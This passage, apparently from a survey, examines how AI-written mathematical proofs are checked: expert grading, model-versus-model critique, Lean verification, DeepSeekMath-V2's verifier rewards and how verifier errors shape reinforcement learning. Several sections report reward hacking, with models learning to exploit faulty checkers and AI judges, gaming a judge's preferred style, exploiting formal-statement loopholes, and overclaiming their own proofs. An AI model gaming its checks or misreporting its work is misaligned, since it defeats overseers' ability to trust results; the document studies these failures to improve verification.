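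The precision figure may be too low or too high. It may be too low because Barkallah and colleagues treat the referees' list of errors as complete. A referee who finds a fatal gap has little reason to look for more, so some unmatched reports may be real errors. It may be too high because GPT-5.5 judged whether its own reports matched the referees', and may have accepted matches too readily. The three remaining systems relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, so the judge may have been prone to some of the same mistakes.

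Some AI graders check only a proof's conclusion. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) used a language model to grade its own system on First Proof's next set of problems. The grader only compared the system's conclusions with the published ones, so a proof that relied on an invented lemma would have passed if it reached the right conclusion.

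### A penalty for wrong proofs

In the third batch, First Proof tried to reduce the number of bad proofs referees had to read. Scores for correctness ran from −1 to 1, and a system received 0 if it left a problem blank or admitted that its solution was only partial. If a correct proof earns 1 and a wrong one −1, submitting raises a system's expected score only when its proof is more than 50% likely to be correct, which rewards systems that can check their own work.

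First Proof (2026) announced the results on 14 October. ProofCouncil, now built around GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of the ten problems, and GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for a total of $36. Siege, a harness from Anthropic, declined to submit proofs for five problems and solved three of the other five. A harness built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, solved none, and every proof it submitted contained major errors.

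Grading still took thirty experts two days, and as proofs become cheaper, the experts' time accounts for an even larger share of the cost of this kind of test. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, warns against pooling the second and third batches because both the problems and the scoring changed.

### Letting models argue about errors

One way to save that time is to ask people a smaller question. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) introduce critique-resilient benchmarking, which counts an answer as correct unless another model can establish an error in it.

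In each round, one model writes a mathematics question and its own answer. A second model can object that the question is badly posed or that the answer is wrong, and a successful objection removes the question. Otherwise, the second model gives its own answer, which the first must either accept or criticise. A criticism needs a "witness", which is evidence that someone can check without reading the whole solution, such as a counterexample to a lemma. Other models judge the dispute, and people decide if those models don't all agree. If the people can't settle it, the round doesn't count.

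The results give each model *b* a strength *β* as an answerer. The probability that its answer survives question *i* from author *a* is

σ(*β*_b − *α*_a − *δ*_{a,i})

where σ is again the logistic function, *α* measures how hard the author's questions tend to be, and *δ* adjusts for the particular question. Marro and colleagues applied this to eight models. The rankings were stable when they resampled the data, and they correlated with results on existing benchmarks. The rankings also stayed consistent when weaker models took over the human adjudicators' role.

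A good ranking doesn't show that the individual verdicts are right. Suppose 40 of 100 answers are wrong and the critics establish an error in 30 of them. Of the 70 answers that survive, 10 are wrong. If critics miss errors about equally often for every model, the ranking barely changes, but anyone who used the surviving answers as an answer key would accept 10 wrong ones. Critics are most likely to miss an error when they share the answerer's mistake, and if the judging models share it too, no human sees the dispute.

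Some of First Proof's rejected proofs contain errors that a short witness can expose. A Momus proof about the geometry of four-dimensional boxes stated two false inequalities. A referee pointed out that multiplying every side length by *c* multiplies one side of each inequality by *c*⁴ and the other by *c*⁵, so neither inequality can hold at every size. A reader can check this without following the rest of the proof. The theorem that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro invented is also easy to expose by opening the cited paper.

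The matroid proof is a harder case. Its central claim is probably true, so there may be no counterexample to find. A critic would have to argue that the proof leaves out too much for anyone to verify it. Marro and colleagues allow this kind of objection but treat it inconsistently. Their formal definition of a surviving answer omits it, while their scoring rules count it as a loss for the answerer if it succeeds. The scoring rules make more sense for proofs, since referees reject work for missing steps as well as false ones. But judges would then have to decide how much detail is enough, which is very different from checking a counterexample.

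### A prover told to defend a wrong answer

In Prover–Verifier Deliberation, one language model (the prover) defends an answer while another (the verifier) questions it. The method selects answers that the verifier accepts without asking for a revision. Zhang and colleagues tested it on Humanity's Last Exam and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The accepted answers were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models, so acceptance was not a reliable sign that an answer was right.

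They also ran two tests in which they told the prover to defend a wrong answer, and the verifier rejected most of these defences. This is encouraging, because such a check has to withstand a prover that argues for a wrong answer. But, as with SOOHAK's flawed problems, the result means little without the rejection rate for correct answers. A model told to defend a wrong answer may also argue less convincingly than one that made the mistake itself. And because these questions have short answers, the verifier could have solved some of them without following the prover's argument.

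Earlier experiments cited by Zhang and colleagues compared this arrangement with debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers. Judges were less accurate with a single model than with debate when the single model defended the wrong answer half the time. With human participants, many of the judges' errors arose because the model obscured the relevant evidence.

Zhang and colleagues' own theory offers a stronger guarantee, but only if each check has a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the prover says. In one of their examples, a conference schedule must meet *J* requirements. If the schedule has a conflict, checking one requirement at random will reveal it with probability at least 1/*J*.

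For a proof, this guarantee could require a lot of checking. If one of 100 steps is wrong, a reviewer who picks steps at random, possibly repeating some, needs 299 checks to bring the risk of missing the error below 5%, while reading every step once takes only 100. Random checks save work only when an error affects many of the possible checks. This happens when Freivalds' method tests a matrix product, but a single bad step in an ordinary proof may not show up anywhere else.

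### Checking answers to open problems

When a model claims to solve an open problem, there is no human proof to compare its solution with, so some benchmarks use problems whose solution is an object that a program can test, such as a graph with certain properties. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* describes the drawbacks of two of these benchmarks, HorizonMath and FrontierMath: Open Problems.

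HorizonMath accepts some formulas because they match a known number to many decimal places, but its creators say these are best regarded as conjectures until someone proves them. It also needs an AI judge to reject answers that just write out the number. FrontierMath: Open Problems removed two problems in July 2026 because their checking programs weren't reliable enough at recognising correct solutions. Its creators estimate that 10% to 40% of the problems can't be solved in the required form. Checking programs can therefore accept wrong answers or reject correct ones, and most open problems don't ask for an object that a program can test.

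FrontierMath Erdős requires proofs in Lean instead. Its conjectures come from problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, and a model can succeed by proving or disproving one. A program called Comparator then checks that the submission proves exactly the given statement and uses no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. It also runs the whole proof again through the kernel, the part of Lean that checks each logical step. Without these safeguards, a model could declare the conjecture to be an axiom, or redefine one of its terms to make it trivial.

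This makes false acceptance of an invalid proof very unlikely. The remaining risk is a bug in Lean, in Comparator or in the isolated environment where the check runs. But a model with a correct argument can still fail if it can't translate the argument into Lean. An OpenAI model solved another of Erdős's problems, about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart, with an 18-page written proof. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked an advanced result that the proof used.

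With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, and four other models solved none. Further attempts, some with larger budgets, brought Astra's total to five. Each solution passed an exact check, so these results are strong evidence of what the model can do. The failures are much harder to interpret, because in some cases a model may have found the right idea but reached the budget limit while writing it in Lean.

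### Does the formal statement say what was meant?

Lean checks a proof against a formal statement, so the statement serves as an answer key and can be wrong, like the keys Epoch AI had to correct in the original FrontierMath. Small differences between ordinary mathematics and Lean can change a problem. For instance, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so it defines 3 − 5 as 0. On paper, *x* − 5 = 0 has one solution, but in Lean the natural numbers 0 to 4 also satisfy it. A model could exploit this difference and give a valid proof that doesn't solve the intended problem.

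Sometimes a problem's original wording is ambiguous. Erdős problem 741 refers to the density of a set of whole numbers, which is roughly the share of numbers up to *N* that belong to the set as *N* grows. That share may settle at one value, or it may keep moving between a higher and a lower one. Adamczewski and Bloom report that an AI agent disproved the claim for densities that settle and proved it for the upper value. The version with the lower value is still open. Only a person can say which of these three versions Erdős meant.

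Most of the formal statements in FrontierMath Erdős come from a public library maintained by Google DeepMind. Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős's problems, reviewed the 18 that an AI had translated. Epoch AI says its own staff aren't Lean experts and it is looking for more reviewers.

*ProofLoom* (2026) built this kind of review into its grading. Its system translates research results on optimisation into Lean, and a person and GPT-5.6 Sol independently rate each translation on a seven-point scale. A translation scores at most 3 if its conclusion is wrong and at most 5 if it assumes a central part of the proof, though Lean might accept either. When the two ratings agree, the human rating is used. The evaluation also includes a stage of expert rulings.

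A much larger set of proofs now awaits review. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% came with a complete Lean proof, but that four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

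thezvi reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that all three withdrawn manuscripts lacked Lean proofs. We would expect this if Lean catches errors, but three cases are weak evidence, because even if withdrawals were unrelated to Lean, all three would lack Lean proofs about one time in five.

If the 42% refers to the 372 problems, reviewers have to compare about 156 formal statements with the originals and read the definitions behind each one, but Lean can check the proofs. Somebody still has to read the proofs for the other 216 or so problems.

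## DeepSeekMath-V2: replacing human graders inside a training loop

Grading 39 proofs for First Proof took thirty mathematicians two days. Training a model to write proofs requires grading far more, because reinforcement learning scores many attempts at each problem and makes the model more likely to repeat what the better ones did. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, a model trained to write proofs using a language model's grades. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team began with experts' scores and had stopped collecting new ones by the end of training.

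### A verifier that learns from experts' scores

The team took 17,503 competition problems from the website Art of Problem Solving and had one of DeepSeek's general models write proofs. The model's first drafts were short and full of mistakes, so the team prompted it to revise them over several rounds. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or missing details got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap got 0. A proof that cited a paper for a result could get 1 only if it also proved that result.

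The verifier reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution. It writes an analysis that lists any problems, then gives a score on the same scale. During training its reward was

*R*_format × *R*_score, with *R*_score = 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|

where *s* is the expert's score, *s*′ is the verifier's, and *R*_format is 1 if the response follows the required layout and 0 if it doesn't. A verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof the expert scored 0 therefore earns 0.5.

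This reward depends only on the score. If a proof has a gap in its third step, a verifier can report a nonexistent error in the fifth, give the same score as the expert, and earn the full reward. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu et al., 2026) measured how often current models do something like this. It compared models' verdicts and reasons with experts' annotations of 888 proofs of university-level problems. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 73% of the flawed proofs, but its reasons matched the experts' for only 55% of all the flawed proofs. So about a quarter of its correct rejections rested on wrong or incomplete reasons.

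### The meta-verifier

To discourage invented errors, Shao and colleagues had experts score the verifier's analyses too, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those scores. It gives 0 if every reported error is unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. If all of them hold up, it gives 1, or 0.5 if the analysis is badly worded or its score doesn't fit the errors it found. The verifier's new reward was

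*R*_V = *R*_format × *R*_score × *R*_meta

where *R*_meta is the meta-verifier's score. The table applies both formulas to a proof with one small gap, which an expert scored 0.5.

| Verifier's analysis | Verifier's score | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the gap | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Finds the gap and invents another error | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Invents an error and misses the gap | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
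| Finds nothing wrong | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last row follows from an instruction to the meta-verifier to treat any analysis that reports no errors as reasonable, "even if there are obvious errors" in the proof. Missed errors can therefore lower the reward only through *R*_score, which needs a correct score for comparison.

The new formula may even discourage the verifier from reporting small gaps. Suppose it can detect that a proof deserves a score of 0.5 but can't reliably locate the gap. Its reward is 0.5 if it reports nothing, 1 if it names a real gap, and 0 if it names a false one, so guessing raises its expected reward only if the guess is more than 50% likely to be right. Fatal errors don't create this incentive to stay silent, because the reward for reporting nothing is then 0.

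After the change, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held back from training, and its scores remained as accurate as before. The accuracy is reassuring, because a verifier that had stopped reporting errors would have got more scores wrong. The rise in quality is weaker evidence, since the meta-verifier rated the analyses and the verifier had just been trained to get high ratings from it.

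Kong and colleagues tested a similar change. They trained one verifier with a reward based only on its verdict and another with a reward that also depended on its reasons, then compared them on 94 new proofs. The second verifier rejected 72% of flawed proofs, compared with 67% for the first, and accepted nearly the same share of valid proofs. On a test this small, the difference is at most four or five proofs. Their meta-verifier's task was also easier than that of DeepSeek's, because it was given the experts' notes on each proof and could therefore penalise a verifier for missing real errors as well as for reporting false ones. The meta-verifier agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time.

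### Rewarding an honest self-assessment

The verifier's scores then served as the reward for a second model, the generator, which writes the proofs. Shao and colleagues noticed that when they asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made the self-assessment part of the reward:

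*R* = *R*_format(*Y*, *Z*) × (*α* × *R*_Y + *β* × *R*_Z)

*R*_Z = *R*_score(*s*′, *s*) × *R*_meta(*Z*)

Here *Y* is the proof and *Z* is the generator's written assessment of it. *R*_Y, also called *s*, is the verifier's score for the proof, and *s*′ is the generator's own score for it. *R*_format is 1 if both parts follow the required layout. *R*_score is 1 − |*s*′ − *s*| as before, and *R*_meta(*Z*) is the meta-verification score for the assessment. The weights are *α* = 0.76 and *β* = 0.24.

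| Verifier's score | Generator's self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, no errors | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0, with an error the verifier doesn't see | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5, with the real gap | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1, no errors | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0, with the real error | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1, no errors | 0 |

A generator that can't solve a problem gets a reward of 0.24 for reporting that its proof is wrong and explaining why. It gets much more for fixing the error before it answers, which is what the team wanted. But the formula rewards agreement with the verifier, which may be wrong. In the second row, a generator that reports a real error in its own proof loses 0.24 if the verifier missed that error.

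In each round, the team trained the verifier first, then started the generator from the verifier's weights and trained it to write proofs. From the second round on, the verifier started from a model that combined verification and proof-writing skills.

### Labelling proofs without people

As the generator improved, its mistakes became subtler and experts needed longer to find them. To speed up the work, the team gave the experts several of the verifier's analyses of each proof. Most of the experts' task was then to check reported errors, which is what the meta-verifier does, so the team tried leaving the experts out. The automated procedure has five steps:

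1. The verifier writes *n* independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a problem, the system runs *m* meta-verifications. The analysis counts as valid if a majority of them confirm its findings.
3. The system looks at the analyses that gave the lowest score. If at least *k* of them are valid, that score becomes the proof's label.
4. If no analysis turns up a legitimate problem, the label is 1.
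5. The team discards any other proof or sends it to an expert.

Suppose a proof argues that the product of four consecutive whole numbers is always divisible by 24 because the numbers include a multiple of 2, a multiple of 3 and a multiple of 4, and 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. The claim is true, but the reasoning is flawed because one number could be both the multiple of 2 and the multiple of 4. For example, 12 is divisible by 2, 3 and 4 but not by 24. A sound proof would add that two of the four numbers are even and that one of these is a multiple of 4, so the product is divisible by 8 as well as by 3.

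Suppose *n* = 8, *m* = 5 and *k* = 2, and the analyses turn out as follows.

| Analysis | Score | Reported problem | Meta-verifications that confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | None | Not needed |
| D | 0.5 | The proof omits a detail about the multiples of 2 and 4 | 4 of 5 |
| E | 0.5 | Same as D | 5 of 5 |
| F | 0 | The key step fails, as the number 12 shows | 5 of 5 |
| G | 0 | Same as F | 3 of 5 |
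| H | 0 | Four consecutive numbers may not include a multiple of 3 | 0 of 5 |

The lowest score is 0, and two of the three analyses that gave it are valid, so the label is 0. D and E describe the same gap as minor, but this doesn't affect the label. If one more meta-verification had rejected G, only F would have been valid, and the team would have discarded the proof or asked an expert. If D, E, F and G had all missed the gap, only H's false complaint would have remained. The meta-verifications would have rejected it, and the flawed proof would have received a label of 1.

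### The evidence that the labels were right

Shao and colleagues report that this procedure entirely replaced human annotation in their last two rounds of training. They say quality checks confirmed that the labels "aligned well with expert judgments", but they don't report how many labels the experts checked or how often the experts agreed with them. They also leave out the values of *n*, *m* and *k*, the number of proofs the experts scored at the start, and the share of proofs that ended up without a label.

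Even a high overall agreement rate could hide frequent errors among the proofs labelled correct. Suppose experts check 1,000 labels, of which 900 are 0 and all correct, and 100 are 1, of which 30 are wrong. The overall agreement is 97%, but 30% of the proofs labelled correct are flawed. A separate agreement rate would be most useful for the proofs labelled 1, because nothing in the procedure checks an analysis that reports no errors.

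Because no people took part in the last two rounds, the team presumably discarded every undecided proof. These would mostly be proofs on which the analyses conflicted, so the verifier would have had less training on the cases that were hardest for it.

### Who graded the competition results

| Test | Result | Graded by |
|---|---|---|
| 91 school-competition problems | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five areas | DeepSeek's verifier |
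| 31 problems considered for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | Better proofs after repeated self-correction | DeepSeek's verifier |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Ahead of Google's gold-medal system on the easier half, "competitive" on the harder half | DeepSeek's experts |
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | Mathematical experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another | Mathematical experts |
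| Putnam 2024 (American undergraduates) | 118 of 120 points; the best human score was 90 | Mathematical experts |

The first two rows are weak evidence of the generator's mathematical ability. The generator was trained to satisfy the same verifier that did the grading, which gave it an advantage over GPT-5 and Gemini.

The experts' grades are much better evidence, although none of them came from the competitions' official graders. For each problem, the experts read only the highest-scoring proof from a large search. The system began with 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. It then picked the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight of its analyses, preferably critical ones, and wrote a revised proof for each pair. It repeated this up to 16 times, or until a proof passed all 64 analyses. One problem could take more than 8,000 revised proofs and about half a million analyses of them.

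So the generator, given this much computing power, can find correct proofs for most problems of this difficulty. The results are less informative about the verifier. In the three competitions, the system fully solved 20 problems, and each of the 20 proofs passed all 64 checks, so the model and the experts agreed on these. On the other four problems, the model "typically" found the real flaws in its own proofs, so there may have been exceptions. The paper doesn't report how many correct proofs the model rejected along the way. The final generator also checked its own proofs during the search, instead of using the verifier from training.

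Problems that the generator can't solve are a harder test for any checker, because even a very low rate of false acceptance per proof can lead to a wrong answer when the system writes thousands of proofs. Suppose each wrong proof independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing every check. If the system writes 8,000 wrong proofs for a problem, there is about a 55% chance that at least one passes. If one does, the search stops and returns it.

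### An error that every analysis misses

The main concern with automated labelling is that all *n* analyses may overlook the same error. If they do, the proof is labelled 1, the next verifier is rewarded for accepting it, and the generator is then rewarded for writing more proofs like it.

Shao and colleagues argue that more checking makes this less likely, because each extra analysis is another chance to find the error. If each analysis has a 10% chance of catching it, eight independent analyses all miss it 43% of the time, but 64 all miss it only 0.1% of the time. If the chance is 1%, 64 analyses still all miss it 53% of the time. If the verifier never detects that kind of error, more analyses won't help, as with the shared blind spots described in the section on CriticGPT.

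A project at the chip company Nvidia provides some of the missing measurements. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a proof-writing system largely on DeepSeek's reward design and tested three versions of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra model as verifiers: the standard model, one trained on examples of proofs and reviews, and one trained with reinforcement learning. Each version graded 300 proofs eight times on the 0, 0.5 and 1 scale. The team used a jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 to decide which proofs were correct.

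| Verifier | Full scores needed | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Trained by reinforcement | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Trained on examples | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both trained models | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both trained models | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| Both trained models | 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

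The difference between 16 and 14 supports DeepSeek's argument. The percentages imply that about 177 of the 300 proofs were wrong, and that for about 28 of these only one or two of the 16 judgments withheld full marks. With fewer judgments, many of those would have slipped through. But about 27 correct proofs also lost full marks on only one or two judgments, so a lone objection was about as likely to be false as true. DeepSeek's procedure uses meta-verification to tell such objections apart. The Nvidia system had no such step when it chose proofs, and it rejected four out of five correct ones. (The team had filled the set with difficult proofs that scored well, so these rates would be different on ordinary ones.)

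More judgments didn't remove every error. The strictest pair accepted 25 proofs, and the jury gave full marks to 23 of them. One of the other two had only a slip in its formal wording. The other relied on a symmetry that doesn't hold, and a counterexample refutes its answer. All three Nemotron models had given this proof full marks all eight times, so DeepSeek's rules would have labelled it 1 based on those 24 analyses.

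The jury's models, from three other companies, did catch the error, which suggests that some of the analyses should come from a different family of models. But the jury also overestimated the Nvidia system's score at the 2026 IMO. Official graders gave the system 30 of 42 points, one more than a gold medal required. The jury and the system's own verifier each estimated about 32, because they gave too much credit on the two problems the system failed to solve. Moshkov and colleagues call this a shared blind spot, which seems a little strong. The four solved problems account for 28 points, so the jury and the verifier each gave the other two proofs a total of about four points instead of two, and the verifier had not accepted either proof.

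*QED* (2026), which describes a system that writes proofs for open research problems, reports better results. Its verifier, based on GPT-5.5, accepted 17 of 214 proofs, and specialists in the relevant fields later accepted all 17. With so few accepted proofs, the true share of wrong proofs among those it accepts could still be as high as 16%, but the problems were harder than any in DeepSeek's tests.

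### What later systems kept and changed

The Nvidia project is the closest thing to an independent replication, but it didn't repeat the whole loop. It set *α* = 1 and *β* = 0, which removes the reward for an accurate self-assessment. It didn't compare training with and without that reward, so it remains unclear how much the self-assessment contributed to DeepSeek's results. Unlike DeepSeek's reward, Nvidia's also didn't depend on training a verifier from experts' scores. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another DeepSeek model, wrote the first proofs for the model that learned from examples, and the training set included 236,360 reviews of proofs and 52,016 reviews of those reviews.

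DeepSeek's method had already spread in this indirect way. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes an experimental model, V3.2-Speciale, trained with DeepSeekMath-V2's data and reward method. According to *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), Nvidia then trained a different model on about 410,000 proofs and 400,000 verifications written by Speciale. A company can get a capable proof checker this way without hiring any mathematicians, but if Speciale consistently misses some kind of error, the new model may well learn to miss it too.

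Kong and colleagues kept people in the process. They trained their verifier on about 2,000 expert annotations, most of them of flawed proofs. This imbalance made the verifier reject too often, and it accepted only 57% of valid proofs in the test. Adding about 1,200 proofs that models had repaired by following the experts' corrections raised that share to 81%. The team then accepted a proof only if it passed all eight separate checks. This raised the share of flawed proofs rejected from 77% to 85% and lowered the share of valid proofs accepted by only two points. Requiring unanimity reduced acceptance of valid proofs far less here than in Nvidia's tests, perhaps because of the valid proofs added to the training data, though the two sets of test proofs also differ in difficulty.

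A generator can also learn to exploit the model that grades it. People checked for this in a sample of proofs by *QED-Nano* (2026), a small open model that matches or beats DeepSeekMath-V2 when a program combines several of its attempts. They found no clear sign of attempts to fool its AI grader, Gemini 3 Pro, although the scores on one olympiad problem differed widely. This is mildly encouraging, but a reader looking for tricks may overlook an honest-looking error that the grader also missed.

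DeepSeek has since added a check that doesn't depend on a language model's judgment. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) combines ordinary written reasoning with formal verification, which exposes gaps in the written argument. It reports a score of 120 out of 120 on the 2025 Putnam.

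## What a verifier's mistakes do to training

DeepSeek's proof writer took its rewards from another model's verdicts, so it could also learn from that model's mistakes. Most reinforcement learning on reasoning problems uses a simpler version of this arrangement. The model answers each problem several times, and a verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 (accept) or 0 (reject). GRPO, a widely used training method, then converts each reward into an "advantage":

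advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose one answer in a group of eight is right and the verifier accepts only that one. The right answer's advantage is 2.65, and each wrong answer's is −0.38. If the verifier rejects the right answer too, all eight advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If it accepts one wrong answer instead of the right one, that wrong answer gets the advantage of 2.65.

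### Random mistakes

Suppose a verifier accepts each wrong answer with probability *a* and rejects each right answer with probability *r*, whatever else the answer contains. A wrong answer then earns *a* on average and a right answer earns 1 − *r*, so the gap between them is

(1 − *r*) − *a* = 1 − *a* − *r*

A perfect verifier has a gap of 1. With *a* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.2, wrong answers earn 0.1 and right answers earn 0.8, so the gap is 0.7. Training still pushes the model towards right answers, but less strongly. Statisticians call this gap Youden's index. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that the model learns if the gap is positive, drifts if it is zero and gets worse if it is negative. In programming experiments with artificial verifier mistakes, the effect of training changed direction at zero, as predicted.

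The slowdown is greater on problems the model rarely solves. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, the same verifier gives 70% of its rewards to wrong answers, because there are so many of them. A right answer is still eight times as likely as a wrong one to earn a reward, so training still favors right answers. But the extra wrong rewards increase the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. The average difference in advantage between right and wrong answers falls to about 45% of what it would be with a perfect verifier, compared with 70% on a problem the model solves half the time.

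Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of verifier errors and find that models often tolerate a lot of random noise. In one study, Lv and colleagues reversed the verdicts on 40% of the questions, which left an average gap of only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics test still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% after training on clean verdicts. When they reversed the verdicts on half of the questions, the model did not learn, as the formula predicts.

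The formula is less useful for predicting how much noise a particular model can take. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of the questions reversed, although the gap was still 0.4. False acceptances also did more harm than false rejections in programming experiments. With a gap of 0.3, a model scored 14.6 when most mistakes were false acceptances and 16.0 when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8 without noise. That makes sense for a model that is usually wrong, because the verifier has far more chances to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one.

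### Mistakes that the model can repeat

A model can't learn to cause a random mistake, but suppose the verifier above always accepts one particular kind of wrong answer. A model that gives that kind of answer earns a reward of 1 every time. On average, a model that is right half the time earns 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, and one that is always right earns only 0.8. Training therefore favours that kind of wrong answer over correct ones.

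A verifier's overall error rate barely reflects a rare trick that always gets wrong answers accepted. If the verifier accepts 10% of other wrong answers, and one in 1,000 wrong answers uses the trick before training, the false-acceptance rate rises only to 10.09%. Training then makes the trick more common.

Gupta and Joshi report that Egashira and colleagues planted faults of this kind in a checker for arithmetic problems. A model trained with one of these faults got 0.6% of problems right, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a sound checker. With another fault, the model stalled at 64.3%. The model didn't exploit a fault that worked only half the time, which fits the calculation, since a model that is right 85% of the time gets more reward from solving the problems than from exploiting the fault. The damage also depended on how often the model triggered the fault by chance before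 training.

AI judges have faults like these even when no one plants them. Gupta and Joshi report that answers with no real content fooled judges between 6% and 81% of the time on average, depending on the judge, and that larger judges weren't reliably harder to fool. In one training run with a vulnerable judge, 94% of the model's outputs ended up using the same exploit. In another experiment, five of ten runs collapsed. Both the judges and the models that learned to fool them were mostly older models.

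Some exploitation is harder to see because the answers still look like reasoning. In a study where the judge scored individual steps, 43% of the model's reward gain disappeared when researchers rephrased its responses. The model had learned to write in a style that the judge scored higher, and only part of its improvement was in the reasoning.

Training can go wrong even when no trick fools the verifier every time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated a verifier that accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected 5% of right answers in some formats and 45% in others. It therefore accepted right answers more often than wrong ones in both cases, by 75 and 35 percentage points. Yet after training, a small model's average score on six mathematics tests fell from 20.3% to 17.6%. One likely reason is that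 the verifier never changed its verdict on a given response, so any wrong response it had accepted would earn a reward each time the model repeated it.

### Rule-based and model-based answer checkers

Many training runs in mathematics use a rule-based checker, a program that compares the final answer with the answer key. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three such programs on a strong open model's answers. Over 99% of the answers the programs accepted were right, but the programs rejected 14% of right answers on average. They also rejected right answers more often when the answers came from strong models than from weak ones, apparently because strong models solve problems whose answers are more complicated.

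Huang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with different checkers. In the hybrid versions, a language model rechecked only the answers the program had rejected. The second column shows how many wrongly rejected answers the language model recovered in a separate test. The last column compares the reward during training with verdicts by GPT-4o, whose verdicts had closely matched people's on a sample of 1,000 answers.

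| Checker | Right answers recovered | Score on AIME 2024 | Reward during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | – | 15.3% | Stayed close to GPT-4o's verdicts |
| Rules and a small language model | 49% | 20.4% | Stayed close |
| Rules and the same model, trained to check answers | 62% | 17.8% | Broke away near step 450 |
| xVerify, which gives a verdict without reasoning first | 78% | 21.7% | Stayed close |

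Training the small checker made it more accurate in the separate test but worse as a source of rewards. Qwen learned to produce outputs that the checker wrongly accepted, and the run eventually collapsed. The 17.8% is from the best point in that run. Across six tests, the untrained checker raised the average score by 2.3 points over rules alone, and training took about a quarter longer.

The untrained checker also had many of the same weaknesses when Huang and colleagues tested it directly. They suspect that Qwen was too weak to find them; a stronger model might have. xVerify resisted nearly all the same attacks, perhaps because it doesn't write out its reasoning, and a checker that does can be misled before it reaches a verdict.

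*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) adds that a strong model-based checker matters most when answers are hard to verify. There is little reason to risk using one for a problem whose answer is a whole number.

Cai and colleagues had less success with TinyV, a small AI judge. The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests for the four models they trained. In the "rechecks" column, TinyV reviewed a random sample of answers that a rule-based checker had rejected.

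| Model | Before training | Rules | TinyV alone | Rules and rechecks | Rechecks and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

TinyV alone was worse than rules for all four models, and it left Llama worse than before training. The rechecks helped only one model. Huang and colleagues rechecked every rejected answer. When only a random sample is rechecked, two equally good answers can earn different rewards, which may partly explain the difference.

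The method in the last column estimates *r* from the rechecks, then gives each accepted answer a weight of *r* and each rejected answer a weight of *r* − 1. With *a* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.2, these weights are 0.2 and −0.8. On average, a right answer then gets 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 and a wrong answer gets −0.7, so training pushes the model away from wrong answers without pushing it toward or away from right ones.

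The correction beat rules alone for every model, but it doesn't identify which verdicts are mistaken. Each weight is the original reward minus 0.8, so the gap between right and wrong answers is still 0.7. The correction also replaces GRPO's group average with a fixed number, so a group of eight rejected answers now pushes the model away from all of them instead of having no effect. Some of the gain may come from this change, and a run with the same weights and a perfect verifier would show how much.

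### How accurate are AI judges?

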